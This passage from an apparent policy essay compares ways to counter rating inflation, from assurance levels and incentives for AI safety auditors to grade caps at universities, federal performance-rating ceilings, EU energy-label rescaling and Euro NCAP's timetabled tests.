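| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, some company documents, a few key staff | Differences between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
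| AAL-2 | Months | Some of a model's internal workings, samples of training and test records, staff in several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data, use of computing power, any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

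At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on the company's own statements. A clean report at this level means that a short search found no glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, so it can find out if the company published only its best results. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the audit's funding to come from someone other than the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

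If auditors had to print the assurance level next to the result, a hospital could see that a good result at AAL-1 is weaker evidence than the same result at AAL-3. But an auditor might inflate the level too, by labeling a brief review AAL-2 to please the client, so the oversight body would have to check the level as well as the conclusion.

An accurate result can also become misleading over time. A developer may change a safety filter or give a model new tools a week after the audit, leaving the old grade attached to a system the auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on, and that the oversight system should flag or downgrade the certificate when one of them changes materially.

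### Paying auditors who find nothing

In Gujarat, the bonuses rewarded auditors for matching the back-check, whether or not they had found a violation. Paying auditors for each violation they find can backfire, as Bova and colleagues (2024) show with a mathematical model in *Both eyes open*. In the model, good auditors spend more on staff and tools, but the government can't tell them apart from bad ones. AI developers can, and some behave safely only when they have a good auditor. That auditor then has no violations to find and earns nothing for preventing them.

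A flat fee doesn't encourage good audits, because a bad auditor receives the same fee and has lower costs. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor unless evidence emerges that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Suppose a good audit costs $1 million more than a careless one, and that developers behave safely if they expect a good audit and unsafely if they don't (the numbers and this simplified version are invented). If the government pays $3 million for each violation found, the good auditor finds none and loses $1 million. The careless auditor also finds none but loses nothing. If the government instead pays $3 million unless it discovers that the auditor missed something, the good auditor earns $2 million after costs. The careless auditor gets the full $3 million unless it is found out. Good auditing pays when

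chance that a missed violation comes to light × fee > extra cost of a good audit

With these numbers, an auditor does better to invest only if the chance of discovery is higher than one in three. A careless auditor expects $1.5 million if that chance is 50%, which is less than it would make by investing, but $2.4 million if the chance is 20%, which is more. The government therefore can't leave everything to the auditors, and back-checks are one way to raise the chance of discovery.

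The bad auditors in this model lack skill rather than honesty, so payments of this kind could supplement random assignment but couldn't replace it. The payments also did less good when Bova and colleagues reduced the number of developers from the standard 50 to about ten, which is discouraging because there are probably fewer than ten developers at the very front of the field. Good audits may also harm society by slowing down developers whose products carry little risk.

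### Insurers with their own money at stake

In the AI Frontiers essay, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes replacing the hired verifier with an insurer by requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client if it overestimated it. It could hire the same specialists a verifier would, and it would have a reason to keep monitoring the developer throughout the policy.

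Another advantage of insurance premiums over grades is that they have no top mark, so an excellent developer can pay a lower premium than a good one. However, premiums also depend on the size of the business and how much the insurer wants the client, so they would be a noisy measure of safety.

One of the two precedents Weil cites is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of electrical products. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and supporters of private verification often cite UL as proof that this arrangement can work. Weil answers that buyers don't want an appliance to catch fire in their own home, so manufacturers need a mark that customers trust. By contrast, if an AI system attacks another company's computers, the developer and its customer may both be unharmed.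 This distinction is fair, but it applies less to a hospital, which has reason to worry about errors in its own patients' notes.

The second precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars and is funded by car insurers. As in the Gujarat system, the carmaker neither chooses the rater nor pays it. Weil's own argument for the institute's accuracy depends on insurers handling so many claims that they soon find out if a supposedly safe car is dangerous.

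AI insurers would have far fewer developers to learn from. A developer could ask five of them for a quote and take the cheapest, which would tend to come from the insurer that had most underestimated the risk. This is a form of rating shopping in which the developer looks for a low price instead of a high grade. Claims would lead the insurer to correct its estimate for common harms, such as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information, but the correction might take decades for rare harms.

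Insurers don't always want accurate ratings either. American life insurers turned to private letter ratings partly because high grades reduced the capital they had to hold. A liability insurer with too little capital could sell cheap policies for years and then fail when a large claim arrived. Weil accepts that the system needs solvency rules and a minimum level of cover.

The lack of past claims need not stop insurers from covering AI. Insurers covered satellites before there was a record of losses, and American insurers formed pools to cover nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Under Weil's plan, policies would last a year, and a major change, such as training a much more capable model, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't judge the risk, which would give developers a reason to be open with them.

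### Catastrophes beyond any insurer's means

An insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer could pay at most $2 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million, so a premium based on that loss would cover 0.2% of the expected damage. For a catastrophe of this size, an insurer has little more reason than a hired auditor to be strict.

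Weil acknowledges this and would add other measures. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Every leading developer might have to help pay for a catastrophe caused by any of them, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. That would give developers a reason to care about their competitors' safety. The government could share the largest losses, and courts could award extra damages after a near miss. But Weil also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any combination of companies could pay.

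Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft, would make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible, but an insurer would still have little reason to insist on an expensive measure that prevented only catastrophes.

Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to work best for ordinary risks from the use of AI, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Their paper's many authors include Weil and staff of the AI Underwriting Company and of UL Solutions, UL's commercial testing company, so it isn't independent support for insurance. But their doubts about insurance carry some weight for the same reason.

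### When a regulator can overrule the rating

A public body could also reserve the right to reject ratings without restricting the choice of rater. American insurance regulators planned to do this with the credit ratings that determine how much capital insurers must hold. Accounts conflict on whether this power took effect in January 2026 as intended, so there is no reliable record yet of how well it works.

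The threat of an override may not deter much inflation if the regulator only corrects the rating. Under the current capital rules, rating a $100 million bond BBB instead of BB-plus frees up about $1.65 million of the insurer's capital. With a 30% chance of correction, the insurer can still expect to free up about $1.16 million. At worst, it has to hold the capital it should have held all along. To make inflation unattractive, the regulator would have to correct almost every inflated rating or impose a penalty, such as no longer accepting ratings from an agency it often has to correct.

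A government that could overrule AI auditors would face the same problem. It would also need enough expertise to disagree with them. Weil makes this objection to licensed verifiers in general, since a government that could reliably judge their work would have less need of them. The objection is weaker if officials only have to recheck a sample, as the engineers did in Gujarat. But with so few developers, a sample large enough to be useful might include part of every audit.

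If officials recheck only ratings that seem suspicious, they will probably correct more mistakes per case, but they won't learn how inflated ratings are overall. To learn that, they need to recheck some ratings at random and be as willing to raise a rating as to lower it. A regulator that only lowered ratings would give auditors a reason to be too harsh, and a politically motivated regulator could lower the ratings of companies it disliked. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make that misuse easier to spot.

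## Does limiting the number of top ratings work?

A regulator can limit the total number of top ratings without knowing the details of any case, whereas overruling a rating requires knowing something about the case that the rater missed or ignored. A limit also eases the collective-action problem that keeps university grades rising, because a strict teacher loses fewer students to a lenient one when both are subject to the same cap on the share of A's.

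Some limits are stricter than others. A forced distribution can fix the share of cases in every grade, so a manager with ten staff might have to rate two as stars and one as a failure even if all ten did equally good work. A ceiling limits only the top grades, and raters can give fewer than it allows. A maximum average or a department-wide target is less strict still, and often depends on colleagues' disapproval to enforce it.

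### Princeton's 35% target

In 2004 Princeton's faculty adopted a guideline that A-range grades (A-plus, A or A-minus) should make up no more than 35% of the grades in each department. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, their share fell from 47% in 2001–04 to 41.8% in 2010–13, still well above the target. It had begun to rise slowly again after 2009 as monitoring grew lax.

The steepest drop came in the two years before the policy took effect, while the faculty were still debating grades. A committee that reviewed the policy in 2014 thought that continued discussion of grading might work as well as a numerical target. It also found that students misread the target as a quota for each course and felt they were competing for a limited number of A's. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) records that the faculty voted that October to drop the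 target and let departments set their own standards.

The committee found no measurable harm to graduates' chances of getting jobs or places at graduate school. The one exception was trainee military officers, whose first assignments depend on how their grades rank. But rivals such as Harvard, Stanford and Yale used the policy to recruit students away from Princeton.

Daniel Marlow, a physics professor, warned at the time that grades would drift upward without a numerical limit. By 2024–25, 66.7% of grades were in the A range, according to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*. Clarence Rowley, who chaired the 2014 committee, now says it may have been "overly optimistic" to leave the matter to departments (Cipriano, 2026, *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*).

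Harvard, which had no target, offers a rough comparison. Its share of A's rose by about 16 percentage points between 2005 and 2015, while Princeton's share of A-range grades barely changed from 39.3% in 2005 to 2010–13. Over the next decade or so, both shares rose by about 20 percentage points or more. The two universities' figures cover different grades, and Princeton's students may also have improved. Still, the target probably held grades down while it lasted, even if conversation caused the first drop.

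Repeal doesn't seem to have made students calmer. Rowley thinks they are much more focused on grades than in the 1990s, and the biologist Fred Hughson told Cipriano that a B feels like a bigger insult when most grades are A's.

### What Wellesley's cap changed

Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, capped the average grade instead. From autumn 2004, the average in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed 3.33, a B-plus. A professor with an unusually good class could go higher by writing a letter to explain why.

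The sciences and economics were already below the limit, so only the other departments had to change. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) estimates the policy's effects by comparing how the two groups of departments changed between 1998 and 2008, using more than 100,000 grades.

| Outcome | Change in the departments that had to lower grades, relative to the others |
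|---|---|
| Average grade | Down 0.17 points, about a sixth of a letter grade |
| Share of straight A's | Down 14 percentage points, from about 29% |
| Share of A's and A-minuses | Down 18 percentage points |
| Share of grades at C-minus or below | No clear change |
| Enrolment in courses under the cap | Down about 19% |
| Students majoring in the department | Down about 30% |
| Students who "strongly recommend" the professor | Down 5 percentage points, from 61% |

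Professors met the limit mostly by replacing A's with B's, which reduced the compression at the top. They didn't fail a few students so that everyone else could keep their A's. The study doesn't test whether the new grades predicted students' later success any better.

The fall in enrolment is good evidence that strict grading drives students away. Uncapped advanced courses in the same departments did not lose students during that period, so falling interest in the subjects does not explain the drop. The lower evaluations also suggest that teachers are right to fear giving fewer A's. Worse teaching is an unlikely explanation for them, because a college-wide rule caused the change in grades.

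Grades fell much more for some students than for others. Black students' grades fell by 0.36 points in the affected departments, about twice the average drop, and grades for students with the lowest verbal test scores fell by 0.30. The large number of A's may have hidden real gaps in learning, in which case the college could now see who needed help. But extra pressure over grades might also have made these students do worse, which Butcher and colleagues note would be a much less encouraging explanation.

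From 2006, average grades in the affected departments crept slightly above the limit, but the policy still achieved most of what the college wanted. However, the departments that complied lost students because the limit didn't require the departments they competed with to change their grading.

### Harvard allows a fifth of the class, plus four

Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to limit A's in every undergraduate course that gives letter grades. From autumn 2027, a teacher may give A's to up to 20% of the undergraduates in a course, plus four more (Harvard FAS, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). A-minuses are unlimited, so a teacher doesn't have to give anyone a low grade.

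| Undergraduates in the course | A's allowed | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 150 | 34 | 23% |

The committee that designed the cap added the four extra A's because small courses tend to attract advanced and highly motivated students. *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment* (2026) supported a cap and calculated that the formula would limit A's to 32% of all grades, roughly half the current share. However, it objected to the extra A's. The formula favours small classes regardless of who takes them. A lecture course with 150 students can give 34 A's, while ten seminars of 15 can give the same students 70.

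The faculty also voted to award honours and prizes by average percentile rank, which measures how students did compared with their classmates. Harvard will use the rank internally and keep it off transcripts. The rank should separate the many students who now tie at the top, but it has no equivalent of the four extra A's, so a good mathematician who comes last in a brilliant class would get a low rank unless Harvard adjusts for the strength of the class.

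In a February survey by the undergraduate association, 85% of respondents rejected the cap on A grades, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. Richard Thomas, a classics professor, expects the cap to cause cut-throat competition in classes of 20 or fewer. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for it, concedes that it will discourage collaboration in some courses with group work.

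CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* reports that some students also fear medical and law schools won't allow for the lower grades. Princeton's experience is reassuring on that point, but students there felt they were competing for A's even though the target didn't apply to individual courses.

*Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, makes a better objection. It argues that a common standard need not produce the same distribution of grades everywhere. Students in Math 55, a famously hard course, have already distinguished themselves by getting that far, and players in the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra have passed a demanding audition.

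### How teachers are adapting

The dean of undergraduate education has urged teachers to treat the cap as an "absolute maximum" a year before it takes effect, and those teaching several large introductory courses have agreed. Rinard, the philosopher who voted for the cap, plans a three-hour final and two written exams for her course on happiness. She writes that the challenge is to keep top marks within the limit while making sure everyone who does truly excellent work can still get an A-minus.

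Harvard's cap on A grades is hardest on the arts. Last year 91% of undergraduates in theatre, dance and media courses got an A, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026). In 2024–25, 150 of the 152 courses in Harvard's three performance and studio departments would have exceeded the cap. Some teachers are now adding detailed scoring guides. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre, gives marks for weekly writing, attendance and punctuality, but he doesn't yet know how to grade a student who performs brilliantly and struggles with these measurable tasks.

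Any cap carries the risk that a teacher who has to separate students will look for differences that are easy to defend but may have little to do with what the grade is supposed to measure. The grades would then be more spread out but no more informative about acting.

Teachers can also avoid the cap by grading a course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Federico Cortese, who conducts the orchestra, does not object to this as long as every performance course does the same. He would no longer have to rank his players against each other, but if nearly everyone passed, the grade would be even less informative than it is now.

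### Bonuses and sabotage

The best-known experiment on forced distributions at work is reported in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013). Participants did a real task in a laboratory, and supervisors gave them ratings that determined their bonuses. Some supervisors could give any ratings they liked, while others had to give different workers different ratings. Workers were about 6 to 12% more productive when supervisors had to differentiate.

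The benefit was less clear among participants who had already worked under unrestricted ratings, as most employees have when a company introduces a quota. When the researchers gave workers a simple way to sabotage each other, the forced distribution did more harm than good.

Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that compared a forced distribution with ratings that supervisors chose freely, and they point out that the participants in this one worked alone. In an office, people can hurt a colleague's chances just by not helping. Pull and Glökler (2020) likewise warn companies in a field study that forced distributions may make employees less cooperative.

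The experiment also measured output rather than the accuracy of the ratings. A quota could make people work harder because they want a scarce bonus, even if supervisors are no better at picking out the best workers. The extra effort might satisfy an employer, but it would be of little use to someone relying on the rating to choose between people or products.

### The US government's 40% ceiling

For years, federal rules banned forced distributions of staff ratings. OPM, the government's personnel agency, lifted the ban for senior executives in October 2025. It did so because most of them received the top two grades despite documented failings, according to OPM's *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025). Under OPM's *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025), an agency with at least five career executives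 may now give those grades to no more than 30% of them, unless the president waives the limit.

A second rule lifted the ban for most other federal staff on 6 August 2026. In late September, OPM set a 40% limit on ratings in the top two grades, which it called "a ceiling, not a target", according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). The limit applies to the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, so employees had only days left to respond to it. In 2024, about 64% of staff on the five-grade scale received one of the top two grades.

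Both limits are in force, but the first ratings under them are too recent to show whether they work. Early reports describe the problems that critics predicted. *‘A rushed and complicated system’* (Heckman, 2026) reports that managers are "playing a numbers game" and that teammates may turn against each other. *IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that one division of the Internal Revenue Service warned staff who get lower ratings against "deliberately choosing mediocrity", evidently because managers there fear that some people will stop trying.

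*‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026) reports a whistleblower's claim that the federal immigration service imposed a forced distribution in 2025, months before the ban ended. If the claim is true, some of the lower ratings that year reflect an arbitrary limit rather than a stricter standard.

Newhouse (2026) reports in *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* that OPM expects the smaller group of top performers to receive bigger bonuses, and has made it easier for agencies to award $25,000. Bigger bonuses should encourage effort, but Berger and colleagues' results suggest that such bonuses could also give employees more reason to undermine each other.

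The ceiling could also make the ratings less informative. If agencies use the whole 40% and split it evenly between the top two grades, each rating can carry at most about 1.4 bits of information, down from 1.6 in 2024, because nearly 60% of staff will get the middle grade. Harvard has so many A's that moving half of them to A-minus would spread its grades out, but the federal ceiling moves people into a grade that was already crowded. A top rating could still become a better sign of excellence if supervisors choose well.

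OPM has also changed some of the conditions that made supervisors lenient. Kupor (2026) explains in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* that the August rule ends the mandatory review of the lowest grade and bars grievances over ratings. Employees therefore have less protection if they are rated lower only because their supervisor has run out of high grades.

Agencies objected that the draft rule's cap would violate the principle of rating people on merit and could damage collaboration, according to FedManager's *Agencies Push Back on OPM Plan to Cap Top Performance Ratings*. OPM's answer is calibration, in which leaders compare employees across work units so that similar performance earns similar ratings. Calibration could help an agency move high grades from a weak team to a strong one, but it can't help if more than 40% of the agency's staff deserve them.

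### The Army keeps a running count

The US Army has limited how often senior raters can give the top rating for much longer, since 1997. Under the current form, a senior rater can call fewer than half of the officers they assess at a given rank "most qualified". If a rater goes over the limit, the Army's personnel office records the extra report one grade lower.

The limit applies to a running total instead of to each year's reports. A colonel who assesses only three majors this year can give two of them the top rating if earlier reports have left enough room. This reduces the problem of small groups, but it also makes an officer's rating depend partly on how generously the colonel rated others in the past.

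Raters can also use a limited supply of top ratings strategically. Army officers have long complained that some senior raters save the top rating for officers about to go before a promotion board, where it matters most, and give newer officers a lower one. The limit reduces the number of top ratings, but some of them reflect how soon an officer faces a board rather than how well the officer performed.

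### Restaurants graded on a curve

Restaurant hygiene grades are closer to product safety ratings, because the customer wants to avoid harm and can't inspect the kitchen. The legal scholar Daniel Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions and reported in 2012 that nearly all restaurants in San Diego had an A. Diners there could learn something from the rare B, but the grades didn't help them choose among the other restaurants.

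King County in Washington State, which includes Seattle, introduced a relative rating system for restaurants in 2017. It averages each restaurant's last four routine inspections and compares the result with other restaurants' in the same area. Roughly the best 50% get "excellent", the next 40% "good" and the remaining 10% "okay". Averaging several visits reduces the effect of one unlucky day. Comparing neighbours reduces the effect of a strict inspector, who is likely to have marked down the other restaurants in the area too.

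The county's ratings are far more spread out than San Diego's because the county designed them to be. The spread alone doesn't show that an "excellent" restaurant is less likely to make people ill than an "okay" one. If one district's restaurants are much cleaner than another's, an "okay" restaurant in the cleaner district might be safer than an "excellent" one in the other.

King County also has a fourth rating, "needs to improve", for restaurants that inspectors recently closed or had to revisit several times. This rating depends on the restaurant's own record, regardless of how its neighbours performed. San Diego's grades mainly helped people spot the few bad restaurants, while King County's ratings also help them choose among the restaurants that are allowed to open.

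### When does a quota mislead?

Quotas are least reliable in small groups, where the share of excellent products varies most by chance. Suppose 20% of all products deserve the top mark and each rater may give it to 20% of a group. Even if the rater judges every product perfectly, some groups will contain more excellent products than the quota allows.

| Products in the group | Top marks allowed | Deserving products that miss out, on average | Share of all deserving products |
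|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 50 | 10 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 200 | 40 | 2.3 | 6% |

When a group contains more excellent products than the quota allows, some of them miss out on top marks. If raters have to use the full quota, on average the same number of top marks will go to undeserving products in groups with too few excellent ones. A ceiling avoids these undeserved marks, because a rater with a weak group can give fewer top marks.

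Rounding makes a percentage limit stricter for small groups. A federal agency with five career executives can give only one a high rating, because two would be 40%, which is over the limit. An agency with seven can give two high ratings.

Limiting the number of top ratings produces wrong ratings when a group is unusually strong or weak, even if the group is large. Imagine an elite Army unit where eight of ten officers are excellent and an ordinary unit where two of ten are. If each commander gives four top ratings, four excellent officers in the elite unit miss out, while two officers in the ordinary unit get top ratings without being excellent. A promotion board that sees only the ratings will choose the wrong people, and ambitious officers will have a reason to avoid the elite unit.

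Harvard's four extra A's are a crude correction for this, because they use class size as a proxy for student quality. A better correction needs an outside measure of how good each group is. But a rater with a reliable measure could use it to check for leniency directly, and would have less need for a quota.

Like any relative grade, a quota also can't show whether a product is safe enough. If every product improved, buyers might still reject some that had become adequate.

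### One A for nine AI companies

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 graded nine companies. A 20% quota would allow 1.8 A's, which rounds down to one. That A would go to Anthropic, which the expert reviewers gave a C-plus.

Harvard's formula would allow five A's. Three would go to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, although none of them earned more than a C. Another would go to either Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which both got a D-minus. A hospital could not use either rule to find out whether any of these companies is safe enough to rely on.

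If the limit were only a ceiling, it would change nothing, because no company in the index has come close to an A.

Under a quota, a company's grade would also depend on which other companies the Future of Life Institute chose to include. With a tenth company, the 20% quota would allow two A's. If the added company were weak, OpenAI would move up to an A without improving.

The companies might also respond as the workers in Berger and colleagues' experiment did. If only one company could get an A, a company that shared a good safety technique might lose the A to a rival, whereas under a fixed standard the rival's improvement wouldn't affect its grade. A company could also gain by sending reviewers damaging information about competitors. Some of that information might be true and useful, but reviewers would need time to work out which parts were.

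### A cap for an auditor with many products

A cap makes more sense for an auditor who rates hundreds of similar products, such as customer-service chatbots. If the auditor gives 190 out of 200 the top mark, leniency is a much more plausible explanation than 190 outstanding chatbots. In a group that large, chance has little effect on how many deserve the mark. A cap would also let the auditor tell a client who demands a better rating that there are none left.

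The limit should apply to a mark above the pass. Every chatbot that met a fixed safety standard would pass, and the auditor could mark up to a fifth of all those it tested as outstanding. A hospital could use the pass to rule out unsafe products and the higher mark to choose among the rest. King County similarly combines an absolute rating for failures with relative ratings for everyone else.

All auditors in the market would need the same limit, since Wellesley's strict departments lost students to departments that the rule did not affect. The groups of products each auditor rates would also have to be similar. Otherwise, an auditor that specialized in the best products would have to deny top ratings to some that deserved them, like the commander of an elite unit. An auditor that wanted to give more top ratings could also take on weak clients to raise the number it was allowed. Random assignment,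 which Gujarat used for its pollution auditors, would solve both problems if there were enough products to share out.

A cap can't ensure that the top marks go to the products that deserve them. An auditor paid by the companies it rates could save top marks for its biggest clients, as some Army raters save them for officers about to face a promotion board. An oversight body would still have to recheck a sample of the ratings, including some products that just missed the top mark.

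A softer version would let an auditor exceed the limit if it published its reasons, much as Wellesley lets a professor write a letter about an exceptional class. The oversight body could then recheck that auditor's top-rated products first. If the recheck confirmed that the products were unusually good, the ratings could stand.

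## Can a scale be reset or put in context instead?

Whoever runs a scale can change what its grades mean while leaving raters free to give any grade. The European Union did this with its energy labels, which grade household appliances from A, the most efficient, down to G. About two-thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A, so the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above it. But according to the European Commission's *Rescaled EU energy labels and transition period* (2021), well over 90% of these appliances sold in 2017 were above A, which means that a machine with an A was among the least efficient tenth.

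The appliance ratings were mostly compressed rather than inflated, because manufacturers had made better appliances. Adding grades above A only postponed the problem, and it misled shoppers who had learned that A meant "best".

### Europe empties class A

In March 2021 the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and that September for light bulbs. The law required the Commission to set the new thresholds so that it expected no product to reach class A at first and most models to take at least ten years to get there. The next reset is triggered when 30% of products are in class A, or 50% are in A and B together, according to a factsheet from consumer groups, BEUC's *The new energy label back to the A-G scale* (2017).

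The thresholds suited some products much better than others. *Energy efficiency of consumer electronics and household appliances in the European Union*, an analysis of the market in spring 2021, found no dishwashers in class A and most televisions in G, but over 40% of washing machine models were already in A or B. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) says that 90% of registered washing machine models reached class A within six years. Ratings for fridges, dishwashers and light bulbs have developed roughly as planned, while a quarter of electronic displays are still in G.

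Judging by the early figures, the washing machine thresholds seem to have been too easy from the start, though a crowded class A can also be a sign that the label worked, since it gave manufacturers a reason to aim for that class. Manufacturers' associations sit on the forum that the Commission consults about new labels, so they can argue for thresholds their products can meet. It isn't clear from the figures whether the associations did so here, or whether the Commission underestimated how fast manufacturers could redesign their machines.

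Rescaling also can't fix leniency. If AI auditors pass weak systems to please their clients, they can be just as lenient in applying a higher threshold.

### What a reset costs

Under the new EU energy label, the same appliance could go from A+++ to B, C or even E. The European Commission's *Improved EU energy label* (2021) acknowledged that this might be confusing and "even disappointing", although the product itself hadn't changed. Shoppers can't convert old classes into new ones, because the test methods often changed too. For four months, manufacturers had to supply both labels.

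Buyers seem to have coped with the change. The European Commission cites a study by Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, which found that the new label made people willing to pay more for top-rated fridges than the old label did. Showing both labels at once did not have that effect, so replacing the old label outright may be best for shoppers.

Researchers need an overlap, meaning some models rated under both the old and new rules, but it doesn't have to appear on the label. Suppose an AI rater tests the same ten models under both sets of rules, and their average score falls from 85 to 60. The change in rules accounts for those 25 points. If the following year's models average 66 under the new rules, that score can fairly be compared with the 60, a rise of six points. The Foundation Model Transparency Index had no such overlap when its criteria became tougher in 2025, and MLCommons would need one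 if it gave AILuminate a safer reference system.

A reset can also disrupt anything that depends on the grade. If a government subsidised only class A appliances and a reset left that class empty, it would have nothing to subsidise. EU rules therefore direct subsidies to the two highest classes that contain a significant number of products. A hospital that requires a certain safety grade in its contracts could avoid the problem by also naming the edition of the scale.

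The biggest drawback of the EU's method is that it is slow. The revisions published in 2019 took four to five years each, and by June 2026 the Commission had revised only six of the 15 labels, although most of the deadlines had passed in 2023. Air conditioners and ovens still carry the old scale. An EU court annulled the vacuum cleaner label in 2018, and the Commission has not replaced it. An AI scale that took five years to revise would be out of date for most of the time it was in use.

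### Car tests on a timetable

Euro NCAP, which gives new European cars up to five stars for safety, tightens its tests on a schedule instead of waiting for five-star ratings to become common. Euro NCAP (2025) announced its largest revision since 2009 and said it would update the tests every three years from then on.

Since 2026 Euro NCAP has given each car separate percentage scores for safe driving (features such as monitoring the driver's attention), crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. The number of stars depends on the weakest category, so excellent airbags can't make up for poor brakes. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) requires 80% in every category for five stars, but phases this in. Safe driving needs only 60% in 2026 and 70% in 2027, and crash avoidance needs 70% in 2026. A car that falls short can borrow up to five points from a neighbouring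 category.

The table applies those thresholds to three cars that got five stars in 2026. The scores come from Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) and, for the Skoda, from alVolante's *Euro NCAP* (2026).

| Car | Safe driving | Crash avoidance | Crash protection | After a crash | Stars in 2026 | Stars by the 2027 thresholds | Stars by the 2028 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
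| Zeekr 7GT | 79% | 89% | 93% | 95% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| BMW iX3 | 73% | 83% | 86% | 95% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Skoda Peaq | 65% | 78% | 94% | 92% | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the three would lose a star by 2028 without getting any worse. Carmakers know this in advance, which gives them time to improve and makes it harder for them to lobby against a threshold after seeing who will miss it. But the phasing-in is also a concession to carmakers, because Euro NCAP introduced it to give them time to develop new cars.

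Five stars is already a common result under the new tests. Both cars in the July 2026 round got it, as did nine of the ten in November and, according to Euro NCAP (2026), three of the four in September. The fourth, the Cupra Raval, scored 91% for crash protection but got only four stars because some driver-assistance equipment wasn't standard (Burnett, 2026, *Three Chinese EVs score five stars in latest Euro NCAP test*). Carmakers may have submitted their best models first, or built them for the new tests. Either way, a buyer choosing between five-star cars has to look at the percentages, which still differ a good deal.

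Old ratings also expire. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of its three-year period plus two more periods, so a car tested in 2026 can keep its stars until the end of 2034. Every year the manufacturer has to confirm that the hardware and software are unchanged, or that the car would still earn its rating. If it doesn't, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating. That lifespan would be far too long for an AI model, but the regular confirmation is worth copying at much shorter intervals.

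An AI rater could copy the timetable too, announcing next year's thresholds and the dangers it will test for. But it couldn't publish the exact questions, because developers could train their models to answer them. Euro NCAP, by contrast, publishes its tests and wants carmakers to build for them, because a car that protects a dummy in a realistic crash will probably protect a person.

### Cornell publishes its median grades

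A rater can also keep the same scale and show how common each grade is. In April 1996 Cornell University's Faculty Senate voted to publish the median (middle) grade of every course online and to print it on transcripts beside the student's own grade. A B-minus in a course with a median of C-plus often reflects a stronger performance than a B-plus in a course with a median of A. The faculty hoped students would be more willing to take strictly graded courses if they could get recognition for doing well in them.

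Grade inflation instead sped up after the course medians were published. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) tested whether students used the medians to find easy courses. According to the Conversable Economist's *Grade inflation evidence from two policies* (2014), the paper found that students did move towards lenient courses, that the most able students did so less, and that these choices explain a significant share of the faster inflation.

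*Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005), an earlier paper by two of the same economists, used more than 800,000 course grades from 1990 to 2004. Before Cornell published the medians, a course's past median had no measurable effect on enrolment. Afterwards, a median one full letter grade higher was associated with 18% more students, and about 45% more in economics. Visits to the web page rose from 48 a day to 103 while students were choosing the next semester's courses.

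The 18% applies to courses above the introductory level that ran once a year and had at least ten students. The effect was no longer clear when the sample also included very small courses and courses offered every semester, many of which are compulsory. A high median might also be a sign of good teaching, which students have good reason to look for.

Average grades can rise this way even if no teacher becomes more lenient. In Bar and Zussman's example, two courses have median grades equivalent to 87.5 and 62.5 out of 100. If students don't know the medians, they choose by interest, half take each course, and the average grade is 75. Once they know, 65% choose the course with the higher median, and the average rises to 78.8.

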